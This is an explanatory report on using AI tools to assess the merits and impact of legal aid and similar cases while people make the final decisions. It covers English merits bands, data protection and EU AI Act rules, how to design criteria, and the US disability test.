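# Using AI to assess the merit and impact of legal cases while people make the final decision

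## What merit assessment and impact scoring are

Merit assessment means judging how strong a legal case is. It usually covers the prospects of success, meaning the estimated chance that the person gets the outcome they seek, and whether the case justifies its cost. Impact scoring means judging how much a case matters to the person, to others in the same position, or to the law. The resulting impact score may be a number or a grade. Legal aid bodies, legal charities, courts, litigation funders and insurers all make some version of these judgements because more people ask for help than they can take on. Litigation funders already use AI tools for part of this work. Similar tools could make recommendations for the others, and a person would make the decision.

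A case can do well on merit and badly on impact, or the reverse. A claim for £15,000 in damages that has a 90% chance of winning but will cost £20,000 to run is a strong case but a poor use of public money. A tenant with a 40% chance of keeping her home will probably lose, though the result matters a great deal to her. The rules for civil legal aid in England and Wales, which uses public money to pay private lawyers for people who cannot afford them, exclude both cases, unless the damages claim would also benefit the wider public.

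### Who asks the two questions

In England and Wales, the Director of Legal Aid Casework, an official who acts independently of ministers, is formally responsible for the decision. The Legal Aid Agency's *Director of Legal Aid Casework Annual Report 2025 to 2026* (2026) says around 989 staff decide individual civil and criminal cases. For early advice and some tribunal work, the Agency delegates the decision to providers, the law firms and charities that do the work. All of them are supposed to apply the legal criteria in the same way for everyone.

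A legal charity has more freedom to choose a case with middling prospects over a near-certain win, because victory would change a rule that affects thousands of people. Courts that select their own cases give impact even more weight, since their main interest is often whether a point of law needs settling. The Appeals Council of the US Social Security Administration, an administrative body that reviews decisions on disability benefits, considers both merit and impact. *A Government Success Story* (Ray and Lubbers, 2015) lists its four grounds for taking a case. Three concern mistakes in the decision: abuse of discretion, an error of law, or findings not supported by substantial evidence. The fourth is a broad issue of policy or procedure that may affect the public interest.

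Litigation funders pay for lawsuits in exchange for a share of any award, so they look for cases that will earn them a return. Bloomberg Government's *AI Helps Litigation Funders Mine Court Dockets for Legal Gold* (2024) puts the industry's worth at $13.5 billion. Legal expenses insurers have already taken the customer's premium, so they ask whether the policy covers the dispute and, usually, whether the customer is more likely than not to win at a sensible cost. These differences matter to anyone buying a tool, because a score designed for funders would rank the tenant's case last, as there is no award to share.

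### The English merits test

The official guide *Work out who qualifies for civil legal aid* tells providers to consider both the likelihood of success and the benefit to the client before they apply. The detailed rules are in regulations from 2013, which ministers have amended several times. The *Table of Delegated Functions Merits Criteria* (2026) authorises decisions under these regulations, so they remain in force. They are a good model of a written test because they turn most of the judgement into separate criteria. A criterion is one written test that a case must meet or that an assessor scores.

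For full representation, where a lawyer takes the case through to a final hearing, the assessor puts the prospects of success into one of seven bands. The right-hand column shows what each band means for an ordinary claim for money.

| Band | Chance of success | Effect on an ordinary claim for money |
|---|---|---|
| Very good | 80% or more | Passes if likely damages exceed likely costs |
| Good | 60% to under 80% | Passes if damages exceed costs by two to one |
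| Moderate | 50% to under 60% | Passes if damages exceed costs by four to one |
| Borderline | Disputed law, facts or expert evidence rule out an estimate | Fails unless the case has significant wider public interest |
| Marginal | 45% to under 50% | Fails unless the case has significant wider public interest |
| Poor | Under 45% | Fails |
| Unclear | No reliable estimate until someone carries out identifiable investigations | May qualify for money to investigate |

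A "borderline" case may stay uncertain up to the final hearing; the term does not mean "close to 50%". In guidance to caseworkers, the Lord Chancellor, the minister responsible for legal aid, contrasts this with an unclear case, which should become clear after some preliminary work.

*The Civil Legal Aid (Merits Criteria) (Amendment) Regulations 2016* added the marginal band and set the ceiling for "poor" at 45%. Legal Action Group's *Merits tests amended from 22nd July* traces the change to a court victory for the Agency, after which the Agency announced that it would stop funding poor and borderline cases. Funding for borderline cases continued in much the same form, but cases under 45% lost it. Scotland does not use percentages. The Scottish Legal Aid Board's *Prospects of success* asks the solicitor to rate the prospects from 1 to 10, describe them with a word from "poor" to "excellent",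 and give reasons.

Success is defined as the outcome a reasonable person would intend to achieve, so a claimant who wins in court but gets less than the other side had formally offered has not succeeded. Assessors must ignore the chance of a settlement when they estimate prospects, but count it when they estimate costs. They must also consider together every point the case depends on. Suppose a claimant has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty, broke it and caused her loss, and each point has a 70% chance, which is "good" on its own. If the three are independent, the chance of proving all of them is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, which is "poor".

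The ratios in the table are one of three ways to weigh cost against benefit. When a case is not mainly about money and has no wider public interest, the assessor asks whether a reasonable person paying privately would go ahead. In the guidance, this person has "reasonable but not super-abundant means", and the lawsuit would be something of a sacrifice for them. The assessor does not consider how strongly the applicant feels about the case.

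Cases of significant wider public interest, and many high-priority types of case, must instead meet the proportionality test, which requires that the likely benefits to the applicant and others justify the likely costs. For priority cases without a wider public interest, the guidance uses a sliding scale, so the further a case falls short of the ratio or the private-payer standard, the more serious the issues must be.

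The rules define two kinds of impact. A case has significant wider public interest if it is a suitable case to bring real benefits to the public, beyond those such cases normally bring, and to benefit an identifiable class of people outside the applicant's family. A case has overwhelming importance to the individual if it concerns life, liberty or physical safety, or an immediate risk of homelessness, and is not mainly a claim for money. Meeting either definition can allow a borderline or marginal case to qualify, but not a poor one. The rules are less strict for some subjects. A tenant defending a possession claim can qualify with marginal prospects even if the case meets neither definition, so the tenant in the earlier example, who failed the prospects test at 40%, would pass it at 46%.

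Much of this assessment is arithmetic once someone has supplied the inputs, but assessors can disagree about the inputs. For example, a claim might have likely damages of £30,000 and likely costs of £12,000, a ratio of 2.5 to one. An assessor who puts the prospects of success at 62% classes them as good, which requires a ratio of two to one, and grants the application. A colleague who puts them at 58% classes them as moderate, which requires four to one, and refuses it.

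### How the merits stage works in immigration cases

*Assessing Eligibility for Immigration Legal Aid* (Summers, 2026), a September report for the charity Public Law Project, examines what happens when providers apply these tests themselves. At the advice stage, called Legal Help, the provider need only find that the benefit to the client is likely to justify the cost. Even a small increase in the chance of asylum may save someone from persecution, so nearly any case passes, and a provider can approve it with little thought about its prospects.

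If the Home Office, the ministry that decides asylum claims, refuses the client, the provider must apply a much stricter test before representing them on appeal. Summers calls this change a "merits cliff-edge". The provider must be satisfied on cost and benefit and find that the client is more likely than not to win. Cases with a 45% to 50% chance of success, and those that are borderline or unclear, qualify only if they involve wider public interest, overwhelming importance or a breach of human rights.

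The payment rules give providers a further reason to avoid asylum appeals. Legal aid pays in arrears, the average wait for an asylum appeal hearing is 67 weeks, and the fee depends on whether the appeal reaches a full hearing. Providers can sometimes bill early for long-running asylum advice, but not for appeals. When Public Law Project contacted providers in south-west England, only half of those willing to take on legal aid work would take appeals. So when a provider makes its first serious estimate of a client's chances, a low estimate would spare it unattractive work. The Agency is unlikely to punish an honest estimate, since it can depart from the provider's view only where that view is "manifestly unreasonable".

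After the Home Office refused his claim, Jean, one of the people Summers interviewed, received the decision letter and a note from his lawyer saying that legal aid would not continue because the case lacked merit. He wrote to the judge himself, by hand. Another lawyer later noticed that his claim had been made on the wrong legal basis.

Summers analysed the contract but did not measure how providers behave, and Jean's story is an illustration. The incentive is evident from the rules, but we don't know how many people go without a lawyer because of it. Even so, the report is a warning to anyone who wants to build a tool from providers' past decisions, because some refusals may reflect cash flow as much as law. Summers also points out that a case's merits can change after the start, because a lawyer who puts in more work and wins a frightened client's trust may end up with a stronger case.

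### The case for standardising, and the case against

People in the same position should get the same answer, but this is harder to ensure as an organisation grows. Ray and Lubbers write that the US system began in 1940 with twelve hearing officers, whom a lawyer from headquarters could coach in person. By 1959 it had 132. They say later data analysis, which included a fixed decision path for staff, made decisions more consistent and accurate, though Ray helped to run that work and so is not neutral. Written criteria also give outsiders something to check, unlike a caseworker's instinct.

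The inconsistency of human assessors can be measured directly by giving the same files to several of them and counting the disagreements. The evidence from English legal aid is less direct. LAPG's *Meeting at BPP 27.02.20 survey results and future work* (2020) reports a 2020 survey by a practitioners' group. Its themes included inconsistent decisions and wrong use of the merits criteria, but these are complaints from lawyers whose applications the Legal Aid Agency handles. Applicants in ordinary cases can appeal to an independent adjudicator, whose view of the prospects binds the Director. The rate at which adjudicators overturn the Agency's decisions would be a useful measure of disagreement, but the Agency does not give it in its annual report.

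Barlow (2023), in *Legal aid*, cites a 2001 study by Tamara Goriely, Pieta Das Gupta and Roger Bowles that compared lawyers' forecasts in English legal aid cases with the results. Of the cases that lawyers had rated above 80%, 47% succeeded, compared with 34% of those rated 60–80% and 30% of those rated 50–60%. The lawyers ranked the groups correctly but greatly overestimated their chances, so their forecasts were poorly calibrated, meaning that the stated chances did not match the results. Lawyers who agree with each other can still make this error, because they could all be too optimistic by the same amount. Cases rated 60–80% ("good") succeeded only four percentage points more often than those rated 50–60% ("moderate"), yet on the £30,000 claim the boundary between those bands separates a grant from a refusal. Barlow calls the study rare, and it is too old to show how well today's assessors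 do.

The argument against standardising is that a mistake in the standard affects everyone assessed under it. England's exceptional case funding scheme provided something close to an experiment on this. The scheme pays for cases outside the normal scope of legal aid when refusing help would breach a person's human rights, or risk doing so. In its first year, 2013–14, it granted 1.7% of immigration applications, four in all. Brooke (2016), in *Three years of exceptional case funding in non inquest cases*, attributes the low success rate that year largely to official guidance that caseworkers were instructed to use, which misstated human rights law. In 2014 the High Court and then the Court of Appeal corrected the law. The immigration grant rate rose to 17.1% in 2014–15 and to 77% in 2015–16, when 325 applicants got funding.

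Among the people the Agency refused was an extremely vulnerable man who could not take a meaningful part in his own immigration case without a lawyer. In a later judgment, which The National Archives publishes, the judge attributed the refusal to "a mistaken view contained in the guidance". The Agency later won an appeal against that judgment, but the correction to the guidance is based on the earlier Court of Appeal ruling, which Summers still treats as the law.

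Caseworkers who faithfully followed the guidance in 2013 would have agreed with one another almost perfectly. A tool built on the same guidance would have reached the same decisions faster, including wrongly refusing cases that met the true criteria. High agreement between assessors is useful only if someone has separately checked that the standard is right.

Barlow would go further and drop the prospects test as a deciding factor. If 100 people each have a 40% chance of winning, all of them fail the test, although about 40 would have won. People with weaker cases may also need a lawyer most, since representation can make the difference between losing and winning. Finland has no prospects criterion, and Norway's guidance forbids deciding an application on prospects alone. But unlike in England, legal aid in those countries does not protect a losing client from the other side's costs, so some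 people with weak cases decide not to pursue them. A body with a fixed budget has to refuse someone, and Barlow's figures are a better argument against narrow percentage bands than against considering prospects at all.

### Three kinds of tool

Hand-written rules are the oldest kind. A lawyer and a programmer turn the criteria into a decision pathway, which fixes the order in which the criteria apply and the result that follows from each answer. The ratio table suits this method well. Given a band, the likely damages and the likely costs, the program returns the same answer every time and shows which line produced it. It cannot determine whether a benefit to the public is "real", because that is an open-textured term, a word in a rule that takes judgement to apply. A person has to answer that question before the program can continue.

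Statistical models learn patterns from past cases, such as which courts, judges and types of claim are associated with success. Funders were using them by 2024. Bloomberg Government describes how Legalist, a US firm with $901 million under management, searched court records with an algorithm it called "the truffle sniffer", then left people to judge each case's value and merit. The models' main weakness is their data, because settlement sums, the figures funders most want, are often confidential. Apex Litigation Finance, a British funder that advertised its ability to predict outcomes, admitted that poor data limited those predictions, and used its model mainly to spot cases to avoid. Such a model can show how often similar cases won, but it cannot take account of a document that nobody has turned into data.

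Language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can work directly with text. A legal aid body can give one a written criterion and an applicant's file and ask whether the criterion is met, which passages support that answer, and what information is missing. The model can propose an answer on an open-textured term, where hand-written rules would need a person to supply one. For example, if the file holds a landlord's letter and a court date, the model can suggest that there is an immediate risk of homelessness and cite both. It can also give a fluent, well-organised reason for a wrong answer, which a busy caseworker may find harder to spot than a blank box on a form.

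## Deciding which steps the tool may take

A body that wants to use AI tools on its cases first has to decide which steps to give them. Assessing a case involves at least six steps: collecting the facts, checking eligibility, assessing merit, scoring impact, accepting or refusing the case, and reviewing any refusal the applicant challenges. A tool that is safe at one step may be dangerous at another, mostly because some mistakes are much easier to correct than others.

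### What a tool could do at each step

Suppose a tenant asks for help with an eviction hearing in 12 days. A tool could collect the facts by translating her messages, reading the landlord's letter, extracting the dates and asking for missing documents. Mistakes at this step are easy to fix if someone shows her the summary, since she knows when her hearing is. If nobody does, the mistakes carry over into every later step. For example, if the tool reads "3/4" as 4 March instead of 3 April, it could close her file because the hearing appears to have passed.

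Checking eligibility mostly means calculating income and savings and confirming that the body covers this type of case. Hand-written rules can do the calculations, and a language model can find the figures in bank statements. But if the tool counts the same wage twice, an applicant may be told she earns too much and give up, and nobody will discover the error. A few eligibility questions, such as whether an applicant and her lodger live as a couple, need a person's judgement.

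To assess merit, a tool could propose a band for the prospects of success, cite the passages that support it and list the evidence still missing. If the estimate is too high, the body pays for a weak case until a lawyer notices, and if it is too low, the tenant may face the hearing alone. Small errors matter most near a boundary, as with the £30,000 claim that passes at 62% and fails at 58%.

A tool has a real advantage over a caseworker in scoring impact, because it can search every file at once. If 30 tenants of one landlord have applied and their files are spread across six caseworkers, a tool could find the pattern when none of the six would. A mistake in scoring impact usually puts a case in the wrong place in the queue, but for someone with a hearing in 12 days, a three-week wait has the same effect as a refusal.

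The tool could also recommend acceptance or refusal, or carry out the decision itself. When an applicant challenges a refusal, the tool could check whether the caseworker dealt with every criterion and find similar cases that the body accepted. A tool that recommended the refusal should not also judge the challenge, since it would probably repeat any mistake it made. A person who had no part in the first decision should do the review, because it is often the body's last chance to correct itself.

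### Why screening someone out is a decision

The early steps can involve decisions too, even when they look like administration. In *When AI Screens People Out, It Is Making a Decision*, Strydom (2026) criticises a supplier for saying that its intake assistant applied a law firm's criteria for choosing clients but did not decide whether anyone had a legal case.

Strydom, who advises employers in New Zealand, imagines a caller who lost his job 80 days ago. Employees there have 90 days to raise most grievances with their employer. The firm's AI assistant rejects him under the firm's criteria, no lawyer sees the enquiry, and he hangs up believing he has learned something about his case. Ten days later the time limit passes, and he can then proceed only if the employer consents or the employment authority gives permission. The same could happen at any service whose applicants face deadlines.

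If the assistant had wrongly accepted him, a lawyer would have read the file and could have corrected the mistake. After a wrongful refusal, in which the body turns away a case that meets its criteria, a lawyer may never read the file.

This also distorts what the body learns about its tool. Suppose the tool wrongly accepts ten cases and wrongly refuses ten. Lawyers report all ten wrong acceptances, but only one of the refused applicants complains. The records then show 11 mistakes, ten of them wrong acceptances, and a manager who trusted those records would make the tool stricter.

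Strydom's main remedy is a fixed set of triggers for referring an enquiry to a person, whatever the tool's assessment. An enquiry is referred if someone has been dismissed, faces a time limit or seems distressed, or if the tool proposes to reject it. If referral depended on the tool's own assessment, cases where it was confidently wrong would not reach a person. A simple rule outside the tool, such as "any date in the next 30 days goes to a caseworker", avoids this. Strydom also recommends auditing a sample of cases weighted towards rejections, which would check both the tool and the people who confirm its rejections.

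### Accept only, rank only, or recommend refusal

There are three main ways to limit the tool's part in the final decision. The tool may recommend only acceptances and leave every other case to a caseworker. It may only rank cases, so that caseworkers know where to start. Or it may recommend both acceptances and refusals.

If 600 of 1,000 applications meet the criteria, and a tool correctly classifies 90% of those that do and 90% of those that don't, it will mark 580 as meeting the criteria, 40 of them wrongly. It will mark the other 420 as failing, though 60 of them come from people who qualify.

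If the tool may only accept, the 580 go through after a light check and caseworkers assess the other 420 from scratch. If a lawyer spends £1,500 on each of the 40 wrong acceptances before stopping, they cost £60,000 in total. But the tool cannot refuse anyone help, and wrongful refusals may fall. Without the tool, caseworkers who wrongly refuse 15% of qualifying applicants would turn away 90 of the 600. With it, they assess only 60 qualifying applicants, so even if these are hard cases and they refuse half, 30 people lose out.

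This design has two weaknesses. First, caseworkers may come to expect a no, because only one in seven of the files they see now should be accepted, compared with six in ten before. The body can counter this by mixing in some files the tool has accepted, without marking them as such, which also tests the tool. Second, if quick acceptances use up the budget, the 60 qualifying applicants in the slower pile will get nothing, unless the body reserves some money for them.

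Ranking can lead to refusals even though the tool never proposes one. If caseworkers can read all 1,000 files in time, the 60 misjudged applicants only wait longer. If they can read only 580, they may never open those 60 files, and the body will in effect have refused 60 qualifying people without anyone deciding to. A ranking tool therefore needs a date by which a person will have read every file, and a rule that moves urgent cases up regardless of their score.

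A tool that also recommends refusals could save the most work, since every file would arrive with a draft answer. The harm depends on how many of its mistakes reviewers catch. If they catch two-thirds of the 60 mistakes, 20 people wrongly lose help, and if they approve every recommendation, all 60 do. A body that does not yet know whether its own staff correct the tool's mistakes should start with a tool that recommends only acceptances, or with one that ranks files if it can guarantee that someone reads every file.

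### When EU law treats a score as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. These exceptions are narrower for sensitive data, such as data about health, ethnic origin or religion.

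The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has rejected the defence that a tool produces only a score and someone else decides. The case was *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), C-634/21, usually known as *SCHUFA* after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked what information it held on her, SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its business customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

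The Court held that "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a probability. The score also affected her significantly, because the German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. Producing a score is therefore itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it. The Court described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person concerned never invokes it.

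Part of the reasoning was that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not find out the logic behind her score. She could not demand it from SCHUFA, which would have made no decision, and the bank generally does not have it.

A legal aid body that buys scores from an outside supplier is in much the same position as the bank. If low scores almost always lead to refusal, the supplier is making automated decisions and needs one of the three exceptions. A body that runs its own tool differs from the parties in SCHUFA because it holds both the score and the logic behind it. The question would then be whether its caseworkers decide anything themselves.

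The Court did not set a percentage for "strongly", but a body can at least count its overrides, the human decisions that depart from the tool's recommendation. Caseworkers' practice resembles that of the German banks if they overrode five of the last 500 low scores, but not if they overrode 150. A low count does not prove a breach, since people have good reason to follow an accurate tool, but the body should be able to explain the count.

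### The UK rules since February 2026

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 in that version with Articles 22A to 22D. The change took full effect on 5 February 2026 and does not apply to earlier decisions. Erskine-Fox reports in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, sees the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

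A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Parliament did not define that phrase, but anyone applying it must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, and ministers can make regulations about which cases count. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by a London local government technology group and a law firm, advises that human review should be timely, competent and more than a token gesture. On that standard, a caseworker is probably meaningfully involved if they read the file, can ask the applicant questions and have the authority to disagree, but probably not if they get through 60 recommended refusals in an hour.

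If a UK body makes a significant decision that is solely automated, it must tell the person affected about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. With those safeguards, the body could in principle let a tool refuse help with a simple debt claim.

Most legal aid work is harder to automate lawfully because an older restriction still applies to sensitive data. A decision that relies even partly on such data may be solely automated only if the person has explicitly consented to the use of all the personal data behind it, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. An asylum claim will usually reveal ethnic origin, religion or political opinions, and a disability discrimination claim will include health data. Meaningful human involvement is more practical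 for such cases.

These rules also apply to the accept-only design, because Article 22A covers any decision with a legal effect, whether good or bad for the applicant. Parliament wrote "adverse legal effect" in the parallel rules for law enforcement, so it could have limited Article 22A to refusals but did not.

### Whether the tool is "high-risk" under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act adds separate duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk, covering matters such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight. A system is high-risk if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III, unless an exception in Article 6(3) applies. Two entries matter for case assessment. Point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities, or others on their behalf, use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential public assistance benefits and services, or to grant or withdraw them. Point 8(a) covers systems that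 help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a set of facts.

The fullest guidance on both is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). A companion part, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Consultation on the draft closed in July 2026. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a software supplier's guide, reports that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year.

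A high-risk system remains high-risk even when a person is in charge. The European Commission reasons that human involvement cannot change what a system is for, and that human oversight is one of the duties that follow from the classification. The Law Society of Ireland had suggested in 2024 that a legal aid tool might not be high-risk if it supported human judgement rather than replacing it, but on the Commission's reading such a tool can still be high-risk. The Commission's examples of high-risk systems include one that recommends to a case handler whether to pay unemployment benefit, and a chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular applicant.

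Article 6(3) exempts a system on the list if it does one of four limited things:

- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- performs a preparatory task for an assessment

The Commission reads all four narrowly. Translating an application, or summarising medical reports that the case handler must also review, can qualify. Scoring or ranking material is too close to a value judgement to be a narrow procedural task. A tool that recommends an outcome in a particular case plays a "decisive role", so it is not preparatory. A supplier cannot avoid this by splitting the product into one module that extracts facts, another that finds similar cases and a third that drafts the answer.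 The Commission would assess the modules as a single system if their joint output materially influences the decision.

The exception also doesn't apply when the system profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things about a person such as their health, finances, reliability or behaviour. A tool that estimates from a tenant's bank statements whether she is likely to fall behind on her rent again is evaluating her, while one that only copies her income from a payslip is not. A quality-control tool that compares completed decisions to find inconsistent ones can qualify for the exception if it looks only at the decisions, but not if it also evaluates the caseworkers who made them.

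Profiling removes the exception for a system already on the Annex III list, but it does not by itself make any other system high-risk.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties for systems on the Annex III list from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the duties begin on 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market or in service when the duties begin get a grace period, which ends if the developer significantly changes the design. Adding refusal recommendations to a ranking tool might well count as such a change. For older systems that public authorities use, the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* gives a final compliance date of 2 August 2030. A supplier that relies on Article 6(3) must still document its reasoning and register the system.

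The data protection rules apply now, and none of this delays them. The AI Act is not part of UK law, so an English charity using a tool only on English cases has to follow only the UK rules.

### A legal aid board, a court and a private charity

A state legal aid board in an EU country might use a tool that recommends a merits band and ranks applicants by impact. The board is a public authority, and the tool helps it evaluate eligibility. It is unclear whether legal aid is an "essential public assistance" service. The Commission's list of examples covers healthcare, social security and social services, but not legal aid. However, the list is only illustrative, and the Commission describes these services as ones that people need to participate fully in society and that applicants typically depend on. Legal aid fits that description well. The Law Society of Ireland also expected that a tool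 that helps decide who qualifies for legal aid would be high-risk.

The board should plan on the tool being high-risk. Using it only to accept cases would not change that, because the European Commission includes systems that only grant a benefit. Using it only to rank cases would not either, since the draft lists prioritising income support applications as a high-risk example. If the board delegates decisions to law firms, as the Legal Aid Agency does in England, a firm that uses such a tool for those decisions acts on the board's behalf, so its tool is covered too.

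A court that uses a tool to help choose which appeals to hear comes under point 8(a). The Commission would exempt a tool that only sorts new claims by type, such as contract or inheritance. The tool would lose that exemption if it also recommended whether a case is admissible, beyond purely technical checks, even if court staff reviewed each recommendation. The high-risk list does not cover assigning cases to judges by specialism and workload. It also does not cover tools used by the parties' own lawyers, so a claimant's solicitor could run the same merit assessment without the high-risk duties.

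A private charity that spends its own money according to its own criteria is neither a public authority nor a court, so its tool is outside both entries even if it profiles applicants and recommends refusals. This changes if the state delegates to the charity decisions about who gets publicly funded help. Litigation funders and legal expenses insurers are also normally outside both entries, and the Act's separate entry on insurance covers only life and health policies.

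The effect on the applicant may be the same in all three cases. A tenant can lose her home whether the charity or the board wrongly refuses her. The charity still has to comply with Article 22 if the refusal affects her significantly, and it has the same practical reasons to have people decide on refusals.

The table gives a cautious starting point for any of these bodies. The last column shows the likely position under the AI Act for a public legal aid board in the EU, assuming legal aid counts as essential public assistance.

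| Step | What the tool may do | What a person does | High-risk for a public board? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting facts | Translate, extract dates and figures, request missing documents | Checks the summary with the applicant | No, if it is separate from the scoring tool and does not profile |
| Checking eligibility | Do the sums and confirm clear passes | Decides every apparent failure | Yes |
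| Assessing merit | Propose a band and cite the evidence | Sets the band | Yes |
| Scoring impact | Find linked cases and suggest an order | Reads every file by a fixed date, urgent ones first | Yes |
| Accepting or refusing | Recommend acceptance; recommend refusal only after testing | Confirms acceptances and decides all refusals | Yes |
| Reviewing a refusal | Flag criteria the caseworker missed and departures from past decisions | Decides afresh, with no part in the first decision | No, if it only flags problems in completed human work and does not profile |

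## Writing the criteria and decision pathways

Once a body knows which steps its tool may take, it has to write down the tests for each one. Most bodies start from rules in prose, such as "we help tenants whose landlords neglect serious repairs". An experienced caseworker can apply that rule because she fills in the gaps from memory. A new colleague or a tool will fill them in differently, so the written tests have to cover them.

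### From a rule to a criterion

Each criterion needs five parts: the element the applicant has to prove, the evidence that counts, the threshold, the exceptions, and what happens when the answer is unknown. The last part is the easiest to forget because the prose rule rarely includes it.

Suppose an English housing charity wants to help tenants with broken heating. Section 11 of the Landlord and Tenant Act 1985 requires landlords to keep the heating in most rented homes in repair and proper working order. A landlord is normally liable for a fault inside the home only after finding out about it and having a reasonable time to fix it. Legal aid generally covers disrepair only when it creates a serious risk to health or safety, and the charity adopts the same limit. It writes its rule in prose: "We take a case if the landlord knows the heating is broken, has not repaired it within a reasonable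 time, and someone in the home is at serious risk of harm."

The table turns that sentence into five criteria. Open-textured terms are in italics, and the numbers of days are the charity's own.

| Element to prove | Evidence that counts | Threshold | Exceptions | If unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The landlord must maintain this heating | Tenancy agreement, rent payments | Home let for under seven years; heating came with it | Some longer social tenancies count; the tenant's own heaters do not | Ask for rent records and carry on |
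| The heating is not in *proper working order* | Photos, video, engineer's report, tenant's account | More likely than not | Damage from the tenant's *misuse* | Ask for a video and room temperatures |
| The landlord knows | Texts, emails, call logs, tenant's account of a call | More likely than not | The landlord's own inspection is enough | Help her report it in writing today; review in three days |
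| A *reasonable time* has passed | Dates of the report and any visits | Guide: three days without any heating from October to April, 14 days otherwise | Shorter for a baby or a *frail* person; longer if the landlord has lent *adequate* heaters | A caseworker decides |
| Someone is at *serious risk* of harm | Ages, illnesses, room temperatures, doctor's letter | A caseworker's judgement | Temporary harm counts | A caseworker phones the same day |

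Suppose a tenant's boiler fails on 2 November. She texts the letting agent on 3 November, gets a reply promising to "look into it", and contacts the charity on 12 November. Her bedroom is at 13°C and her three-year-old has asthma. The tenancy agreement, a video and the text settle the first three criteria. Nine days have passed since her text, and the charity's guide is three. For the fifth criterion, a tool can show a caseworker the temperature, the child's age and the asthma, and the caseworker decides whether they amount to a serious risk.

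If she phoned the agent instead and has no record of the call, her own account of it is still evidence, and a caseworker may well believe it. It would be careless to write a pathway that treats "no record" as "the landlord does not know" and leads to a refusal. If the caseworker is still unsure, the tenant reports the fault in writing that day, and the case can go ahead three days later.

How a pathway treats unknown answers can matter more than any threshold. If a pathway requires a "yes" to five questions, and 10% of qualifying applicants leave each one blank, only 59% (0.9⁵) will answer all five, assuming the gaps are independent. Treating a blank as a "no" would wrongly refuse the other 41%.

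The three-day guide makes one open-textured term easier to apply, but it would not bind a court. If the charity forgets this, a caseworker may tell a tenant with a newborn baby that the law gives her landlord three days. The author should therefore keep the legal term in the criterion and label the number as a guide. No number would work for "serious risk", since 13°C is unpleasant for a healthy adult and dangerous for some 85-year-olds.

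The author should also split any question that contains two tests. A "no" to "Did the landlord know and fail to act?" could mean that the landlord didn't know or that the landlord did the repair. Two caseworkers who separately apply a draft to the same 20 closed files will find most problems of this kind, because their answers will differ.

### The five-step disability test

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) has been doing this work on a far larger scale for decades. It receives about 2.2 million disability claims a year, and its regulations set out a test with five steps for adults. The SSA Office of the Inspector General (2019), in *The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies*, summarises them:

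1. Is the claimant doing "substantial gainful activity", which in 2018 usually meant earning more than $1,180 a month, or $1,970 for a blind person? If so, the agency refuses the claim.
2. Does she have a severe physical or mental impairment that doctors can establish and that meets the duration rule? If not, the agency refuses.
3. Does the impairment meet or medically equal one on the agency's official list? If so, she is disabled.
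4. Can she still do her past work, given her "residual functional capacity", meaning the most she can do despite her limitations? If so, the agency refuses. If not, it goes on to step five.
5. Can she do any other work, given that capacity, her age, her education and her work experience? If not, she is disabled. If so, the agency refuses.

The easiest question comes first, since staff can often answer it from earnings records without reading a medical file. The adjudicator also takes the medical steps in order, but requests the evidence for steps two to five at the same time. Otherwise a claimant who reached step five might wait for four separate rounds of records.

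Step two combines a fixed rule with one that requires judgment. The fixed rule is that the impairment must have lasted, or be likely to last, at least 12 months, unless it is likely to result in death. The impairment must also be severe, which the Social Security Administration defines as one that "significantly limits" a person's ability to do basic work activities. This definition narrows the question to work, but someone still has to decide what "significantly" means.

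At step five the agency went further and wrote tables, known as the grid rules, that require a finding of "disabled" or "not disabled" for particular combinations of capacity, age, education and experience. The tables made decisions more consistent and reduced the need for expert witnesses on employment. However, they can be applied only after someone has assessed the claimant's capacity, which is often the hardest judgement in the case.

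Even experts can get a branch wrong. Glaze, Ho and colleagues (2022) list the same steps in *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication*, a handbook chapter on the agency's use of AI, but they say that a claimant who cannot do her past work is disabled at step four. Gerald Ray, who co-wrote the chapter, helped build the agency's decision tree. A program that followed their list would award benefits to a roofer whose bad back kept him from roofing, without checking whether he could do a desk job. The five steps have only six possible endings, so a tester could catch this mistake by inventing one claimant for each ending and checking the results.

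### From 2,000 outcomes to 500 questions

There are many more than six endings once the agency's detailed policies are included. Members of the Appeals Council, which reviews judges' decisions within the agency, mapped the policies into a decision tree showing the correct path to each of about 2,000 types of decision. The Council wanted to know whether judges had considered the right questions in the right order, and had used judgement where the policy called for it. Ray and Lubbers write that the Council did not intend the tree to direct judges' conclusions, because many steps need judgement.

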